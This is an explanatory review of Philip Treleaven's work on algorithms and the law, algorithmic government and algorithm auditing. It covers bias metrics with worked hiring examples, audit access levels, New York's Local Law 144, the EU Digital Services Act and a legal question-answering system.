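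A program's actions can have legal effect even if the program is not a legal person. When a driver buys a ticket from a parking machine, the contract is with the owner of the car park. Courts can treat trading programs in a similar way. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about programs that had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined the programmer's state of mind. This approach works for programs that, like those, always respond to the same input in the same way. It is harder to apply when a system has learned a response that nobody chose, and the case for legal personhood is strongest for such systems. Sales (2021), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, asked how legal doctrine should adapt to computers that generate their own solutions without direct human control.

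But personhood could also protect the people who build or use an algorithm. Suppose a bank sets up its trading algorithm as a separate legal person with £1 million, and the algorithm causes £50 million of damage. The victims could recover only £1 million from the algorithm, whereas today they could sue the bank for the full £50 million. Barnett and colleagues described how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in half an hour after deploying an untested algorithm. Knight bore that loss itself, which gives other firms a good reason to test their algorithms.

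Barnett and colleagues did not address this objection in their post, but the insurance they proposed would partly meet it, since victims could claim on the policy. However, the law can equally require the owner to insure. Britain did this for driverless cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer pays the victims and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The post also suggested a possible new regulator like the Health and Safety Executive, with a code of sanctions. Neither insurance nor a regulator requires artificial persons, so these practical proposals are stronger than the argument for personhood, and they are the ones Treleaven later developed in his work on auditing.

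### Settling disputes and running public services

In "Algorithmic Dispute Resolution" (*The Computer Journal*, 2018), Barnett and Treleaven had already proposed using AI and blockchain to automate the dispute resolution done by lawyers, mediators and arbitrators. How much can be automated depends on the dispute. Treleaven and Batrinca had described a chain of smart contracts that follows goods from a Chinese factory to a European shop and pays each party as its stage is completed. Suppose one of these contracts deducts 1 per cent of a £50,000 price for each day of delay. If the goods are three days late according to the port's records, the program deducts £1,500. But if the shop complains that the goods arrived damaged, a person has to inspect them and decide who was at fault. Barnett and colleagues cited the American legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, who concluded in 1977 that decisions on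 facts must remain with humans.

Programs can also predict how a court would decide, which may persuade the parties to settle. Barnett and colleagues noted that this was becoming more common in France, although in 2019 France banned the use of named judges' data to predict their decisions. The predictions are based on past cases, so they may discourage the claims that would have changed the law. *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* proposes to address this by requiring developers, lawyers and the people affected to challenge how such systems work. People would then keep the right to challenge the program and the job of finding the facts.

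In "Algorithmic Government" (2019), Treleaven and Zeynep Engin proposed extending automation to the rest of the state. Chatbots would deal with the public, sensors would help manage infrastructure, distributed ledgers would hold public records, and some laws would become smart contracts. Automated advisers would support the civil servants responsible for these services without replacing them.

### The state in four layers

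Six years later Engin and Treleaven returned to the subject with the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft and the statistician David Hand. In *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025), they divided digital government into four layers, an arrangement borrowed from the design of computer networks.

A payment for new parents can illustrate all four layers. The foundation layer, or digital public infrastructure, confirms who the parents are and passes the birth record between departments. The intelligence layer analyses data for policy, for example to estimate how many eligible families never claim. The process layer applies the eligibility rules. The service layer, often built with private companies, is the app where the parents see their payment. If birth records arrive late, a better app will not get the money to parents any sooner. The framework's main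 practical point is that weaknesses in the lower layers limit what the upper ones can do.

Engin and colleagues also distinguished uses of algorithms in government by how much authority people keep. In government "through" algorithms, officials supervise programs that apply fixed rules, as in tax processing. In government "by" algorithms, the program makes much of the decision, such as where to send police patrols, and people often only review it. Government "with" algorithms is a partnership in which planners, for example, use a model's results in their own deliberations. Government "of" algorithms means the rules for algorithms themselves, such as the impact assessments that Canada requires. Engin and colleagues wanted systems to pass unusual cases to a person easily. That is hardest in government "by" algorithms, because the system must first detect that a case is unusual, and a busy reviewer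 may approve whatever it recommends.

Engin and colleagues concluded from case studies of Estonia, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom that success requires balanced development across the layers. The cases show that the layers correspond to real systems. Estonia, for instance, has a national data exchange called X-Road and a "no legacy" policy of continually modernising old technology. But four countries are too few to show that balance causes success. Estonia and Singapore are small and have worked on digital government for decades, which could explain their results equally well. The framework is also hard to test because it treats the layers as both independent and strongly dependent on one another, so almost any country's experience would fit. It would be better to measure each layer in many countries and check whether those with one weak layer do worse than those with the same average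 but no weak layer.

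## Algorithm auditing and the testing of language models, 2021 to 2026

### A paper and a company

Barnett, Koshiyama and Treleaven called for algorithms to be tested and certified in 2019. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2021) described how to do this in *Towards Algorithm Auditing*, and predicted an industry that would audit algorithms much as accountants audit companies. Treleaven was third of the preprint's 20 authors, after Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, a philosopher who had joined UCL's computer science department in 2018. A shorter version appeared as *Algorithm Auditing*. The full paper, by then with 22 authors, came out in *Royal Society Open Science* in May 2024.

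Koshiyama's abstract for the 2021 version opened with the examples of Volkswagen's emissions scandal and Knight Capital's trading loss. The 2024 abstract replaced them with a Google photo classifier that labelled a black couple as gorillas and a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages.

Koshiyama and Kazim also founded Holistic AI, a London company that sells audits and software for managing AI risks. Kazim told Eva Behrens, in *5 Q’s for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI* (2022), that Koshiyama and his co-authors developed the framework, tried it in practice and then spun the company out of UCL. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED (12962678)*, the company dates from 20 October 2020, before the preprint appeared.

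Kazim's interview and Holistic AI's *OUR FOUNDATION* name only Koshiyama and Kazim as founders, and neither gives Treleaven a role in the company. His documented funding for the work is a Cisco research grant, which Koshiyama and colleagues acknowledged on behalf of Koshiyama and Treleaven. Still, the paper forecasts strong demand for a service that its first two authors sell, so the forecast needs checking against outside evidence.

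### What an audit covers

*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) defined algorithm auditing as assessing, monitoring and assuring an algorithm's safety, legality and ethics. It divided auditing into four activities: development, which includes documenting how the system was built; assessment, which tests how the system behaves; mitigation, which fixes problems; and assurance, a declaration that the system meets a stated standard or rule. A system may go through these activities several times, because fixing one problem can cause another.

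The assessment looks at four risks. Robustness is partly a matter of ordinary accuracy, but an auditor also wants to know what happens when somebody tampers with the inputs. If L is the error the model f makes on an input x with correct answer y, the two quantities are:

expected loss = average of L(y, f(x))

adversarial risk = average of the largest L(y, f(x + δ)) over all small changes δ

Suppose a credit model is right about 90 applicants in 100, but a £100 change in stated income would reverse its decision on 20 of those 90. Its accuracy is 90 per cent in normal use and 70 per cent when applicants know what to change.

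Bias means unfair treatment of people or groups. Explainability means that users and developers can understand the system's decisions, and privacy means that it doesn't leak personal or critical data. Explainability and privacy can conflict with each other or with the other criteria. For example, an auditor may need to know applicants' sex or ethnicity to measure bias, while privacy rules push firms to collect less data. Explanations can also expose bias. In a mortgage example, Koshiyama and colleagues found that income affected the model's decisions considerably more for women than for men, although nobody had given the model the applicants' sex.

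In a July 2024 summary for the OECD, also called *Towards algorithm auditing*, Koshiyama, Kazim and two co-authors added efficacy as a fifth risk, meaning that a system may do its job badly even when nobody attacks it. The earlier paper had counted this under robustness.

### Measuring bias in a hiring program

Suppose an employer uses a program to choose applicants for interview, and 100 people apply from each of two groups.

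| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 35 |
| Unqualified and selected | 12 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected (true positive rate, TPR) | 80% | 70% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected (false positive rate, FPR) | 30% | 20% |

The simplest measure is the statistical parity difference, one group's selection rate minus the other's, which here is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. This program would fail under the limits of −0.1 and 0.1 that Koshiyama and colleagues used in an illustration.

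The average odds difference compares people who are equally qualified:

½ [(FPR of A − FPR of B) + (TPR of A − TPR of B)] = ½ [(0.3 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.7)] = 0.10

The two results differ because group B has fewer qualified applicants. If the program had selected qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rates as in group A, it would have selected 40 qualified and 15 unqualified people from group B, or 55 in all. So 5 of the 15 percentage points come from the difference in qualifications and the other 10 from the program. A perfect program, which selected all the qualified applicants and no others, would have an average odds difference of zero but a parity difference of 0.10, exactly at the limit. Koshiyama and colleagues accepted that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once.

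The average odds difference has its own weakness because its two halves can cancel out. If the program selected 70 per cent of group A's qualified applicants and 80 per cent of group B's, with the other rates unchanged, the result would be zero, even though group A's qualified applicants would do worse than group B's and its unqualified applicants would do better. An auditor should therefore also report the two rates separately.

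### Seven levels of access

How much the company discloses determines which of these measures an auditor can calculate. Computer scientists usually distinguish "black-box" testing, done from outside the system, from "white-box" testing, where the auditor can see everything inside it. Koshiyama and colleagues added five more levels around and between these two.

| Level | What the auditor can use | What this allows for bias | Typical application |
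|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paperwork and checklists | A checklist | Sales forecasting |
| 2 | The model, run on made-up inputs | A search for inputs that produce unfair results | Cyber security |
| 3 | Also the real input data | Selection rates by group | Recruitment |
| 4 | Also the true outcomes | Error rates by group | Credit scoring |
| 5 | Also the model's adjustable parameters | Whether the bias measures are stable | Facial recognition |
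| 6 | Also the goal the model was trained on | The trade-off between bias and accuracy | Algorithmic trading |
| 7 | Everything, including the type of model | Whether another model would be fairer | Self-driving vehicles |

In the hiring example, the parity difference requires level 3 and the average odds difference requires level 4, because for the latter the auditor must know who was really qualified. This is hard to find out because an employer learns how well the people it hired do the job, but never how the rejected applicants would have done. Somebody would have to judge all 200 applicants independently of the program.

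### What the two audit laws require

Koshiyama and colleagues named two laws that already required audits and assigned each a level. Neither assignment fits the law well.

The first is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer may use a program that substantially helps to decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. According to the paper, this requires level 4. But the city's rules require the selection rate of each sex and ethnic group, divided by the highest group's rate. In the hiring example, that is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. This calculation doesn't use true outcomes, so level 3 is enough according to the paper's table, which lists recruitment as the typical application of level 3. The mistake may come from confusing two meanings of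 "outcome", the program's decision and how the applicant would have turned out.

In practice the auditor can work with less than level 3, because a list of past applicants, with each person's group and result, is enough to calculate the ratio without running the program. The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, and keep using the program.

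The second law is the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Koshiyama and colleagues put it at level 1 because auditors assess the platforms' processes for reducing risk. Much of the audit does concern those processes, but Article 37 of the Act also obliges platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. The European Commission's detailed rules also provide for tests of algorithmic systems. An auditor who doubts a platform's description of its recommendation system can therefore ask for data and tests as well as documents.

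### Local Law 144 in practice

The New York law has produced few audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 and the required notices to applicants for 13. The other employers may still have complied, since some used no such program and each employer decides for itself whether its program "substantially" helps with decisions. An employer with a poor result can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing, so the published audits probably make hiring programs look fairer than they are.

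Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, wrote that most AI systems did not have to undergo independent testing for the range of risks they pose. In a related study, *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that even New York had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

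Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Should risk depend on the sector?

A law could limit audits to high-risk systems, but it would first have to define them. Koshiyama and colleagues objected to defining them by sector, for example by treating all healthcare software as high-risk. They argued that this would stifle innovation by making companies too cautious and autonomous systems too expensive. A simple chatbot for booking medical appointments might no longer be worth building. Such a rule would also hinder useful but risky systems, such as medical AI that could save lives.

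Classifying systems by sector still has some advantages. A regulator can easily tell that a product is for hospitals, but its risk in use depends on facts that the developer knows best and has an interest in playing down. Software that looks harmless can also do damage in a sensitive setting. For example, a booking chatbot may delay treatment if it fails to recognise an urgent case. Koshiyama and colleagues themselves complained that classifying systems by use leaves it unclear how to assess unintended consequences.

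Their objection also overstated the proposal. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI generally classed an AI application as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were high-risk. It gave hospital appointment scheduling as an example that would normally not qualify. The EU's AI Act of 2024 then listed particular uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, which addresses most of the complaint about whole sectors.

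### Independence, certificates and insurance

Critics of the new industry worried about bad audits. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in 2022 that an audit without clear standards could give false assurance and even excuse the harm it was meant to prevent. They described a privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly during a period when courts were ruling against the company.

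Their longest example is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors were independent enough to publish an 89-page report in 2020 that severely criticised the company. But Facebook promised only to adopt more of their proposals, and nothing obliged it to. The Digital Services Act handles this better, because a platform that receives a negative audit must explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't.

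The paper's framework is weaker on independence. Koshiyama and colleagues thought level 7 access better suited to internal auditors or in-house consultants, because it reveals trade secrets. In their table, they accordingly recommend internal auditing for self-driving vehicles and guidelines for sales forecasting. The most dangerous systems would get the most thorough audits, but the auditors would be the least independent. Outsiders could do this work under confidentiality agreements, which the paper mentions but does not make standard practice.

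Including mitigation in an audit creates another conflict of interest. Kazim told Behrens that Holistic AI finds problems, recommends fixes and, once the client has made them, declares the system assured. He compared this to a medical diagnosis and thought the analogy with financial auditing was limited. But an auditor who recommended a fix has a reason to find that it worked. After the Enron scandal, the United States barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, for much the same reason.

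Koshiyama and colleagues proposed separate certificates for a whole system, a single property such as privacy, the engineers, and a "responsible AI officer" inside the company. The public could at least learn from these what had been tested, but they would not make the tester independent. Koshiyama and colleagues also left open how a certifying authority should differ from an auditor.

Insurance is the more promising proposal, because an insurer loses money if it relies on a lax audit. Suppose a hiring program has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a £10 million claim, which is an expected cost of £200,000 a year. If a credible audit and the resulting fixes halve the chance, the insurer can cut the annual premium by up to £100,000, which gives the employer a financial reason to choose an auditor the insurer trusts. The 2 per cent is hard to estimate, because insurers have long records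 of car accidents but few of harm done by algorithms, and many victims of a biased hiring program don't claim because they never find out about the bias.

Large accounting firms may also shape the industry more than any published framework. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional auditors' standard methods, subcontracting and tight timetables could stifle more ambitious technical work.

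### The forecast of compulsory audits

In August 2021 Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim predicted in *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI* that governments, businesses and society would eventually require algorithm audits. The 2024 paper repeated this prediction and forecast exponential growth over the next decade. The prediction that audits would be required has no deadline, so later events can only show how far it has come true.

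By late 2026 the prediction had partly come true. The two laws were in force, but they covered only hiring programs in one city and a few dozen large platforms and search engines. The EU's AI Act lets developers do their own assessments of most of the high-risk systems it lists. In Britain, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) discussed how regulators might support audits, but warned that it did not indicate current or future policy.

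The developers of the most capable AI systems in the United States were voluntarily moving towards outside audits. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with the industry, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose representatives met the administration's task force in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

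Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that control standards and board reviews are scheduled for January. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors before they have the standards, whereas Goodman and Trehu's criticism implies that the standards should come first. Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim were right that demand for audits would grow, but laws requiring audits have come more slowly and so far have not covered the systems that most concern governments.

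### Answering questions about the law

Local Law 144 was also the test case for *HyPA-RAG* (Kalra, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language-model system that answers questions about the law. The system resembles the "intelligent regulatory advisor" Treleaven proposed in 2017. Most of the team worked at Holistic AI. Treleaven, the last of the seven authors, was listed under UCL alone.

Language models sometimes invent legal rules, and their training data may predate a change in the law. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces both problems by finding relevant passages and giving them to the model with the question. A standard RAG system always fetches the same number of passages, which may be too few for a question that combines a definition, a deadline and an exception, or too many for a simple one.

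Kalra and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate how many passages a question needs. In the two-category version, a simple question gets five passages and three rewordings of the query, and a complex one gets ten passages and five rewordings. The system searches by keyword and by meaning, then merges the two ranked lists. The usual formula scores a passage by adding 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each list. A passage ranked second in both lists therefore scores 0.0323, slightly more than the 0.0318 for a passage ranked first in one and fifth in the other.

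The "hybrid" version also uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked triples such as (employer, must publish, audit summary) and can connect rules from different parts of the law. Another model, an optional reranker, reorders the passages by relevance.

The team tested the systems on a 15-page text of the law and the city's rules. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and answers that scored 4 or higher counted as correct. The adaptive systems described below use three categories of question.

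| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo without retrieval | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o-Mini without retrieval | 45.7% |
| Ten passages for every question | 76.6% |
| Adaptive | 81.4% |
| Adaptive with knowledge graph | 79.2% |
| Adaptive with reranker | 81.8% |
| Adaptive with knowledge graph and reranker | 84.0% |

Retrieval made by far the largest difference. Adapting the number of passages and rewordings helped a little more, but the knowledge graph made the results worse until the team added a reranker. The percentages for the retrieval systems are consistent with a test of 269 questions. If the test had that many, the best system beat the adaptive one with a reranker by only six questions, which could easily be chance. The main comparison also omits the obvious alternative of giving the model all 15 pages, which might work as well as any search for a law this short.

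*Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026), which covers a system for comparing AI rules across jurisdictions, later repeated the more favourable summary. It credited the combination of keyword search, search by meaning and a knowledge graph with significant improvements. The table is much stronger evidence for retrieval in general than for the knowledge graph.

Treleaven also co-wrote *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared safety tests of a language model on its own with tests of the same model working as an agent. It found that each kind of test can reveal weaknesses the other misses.
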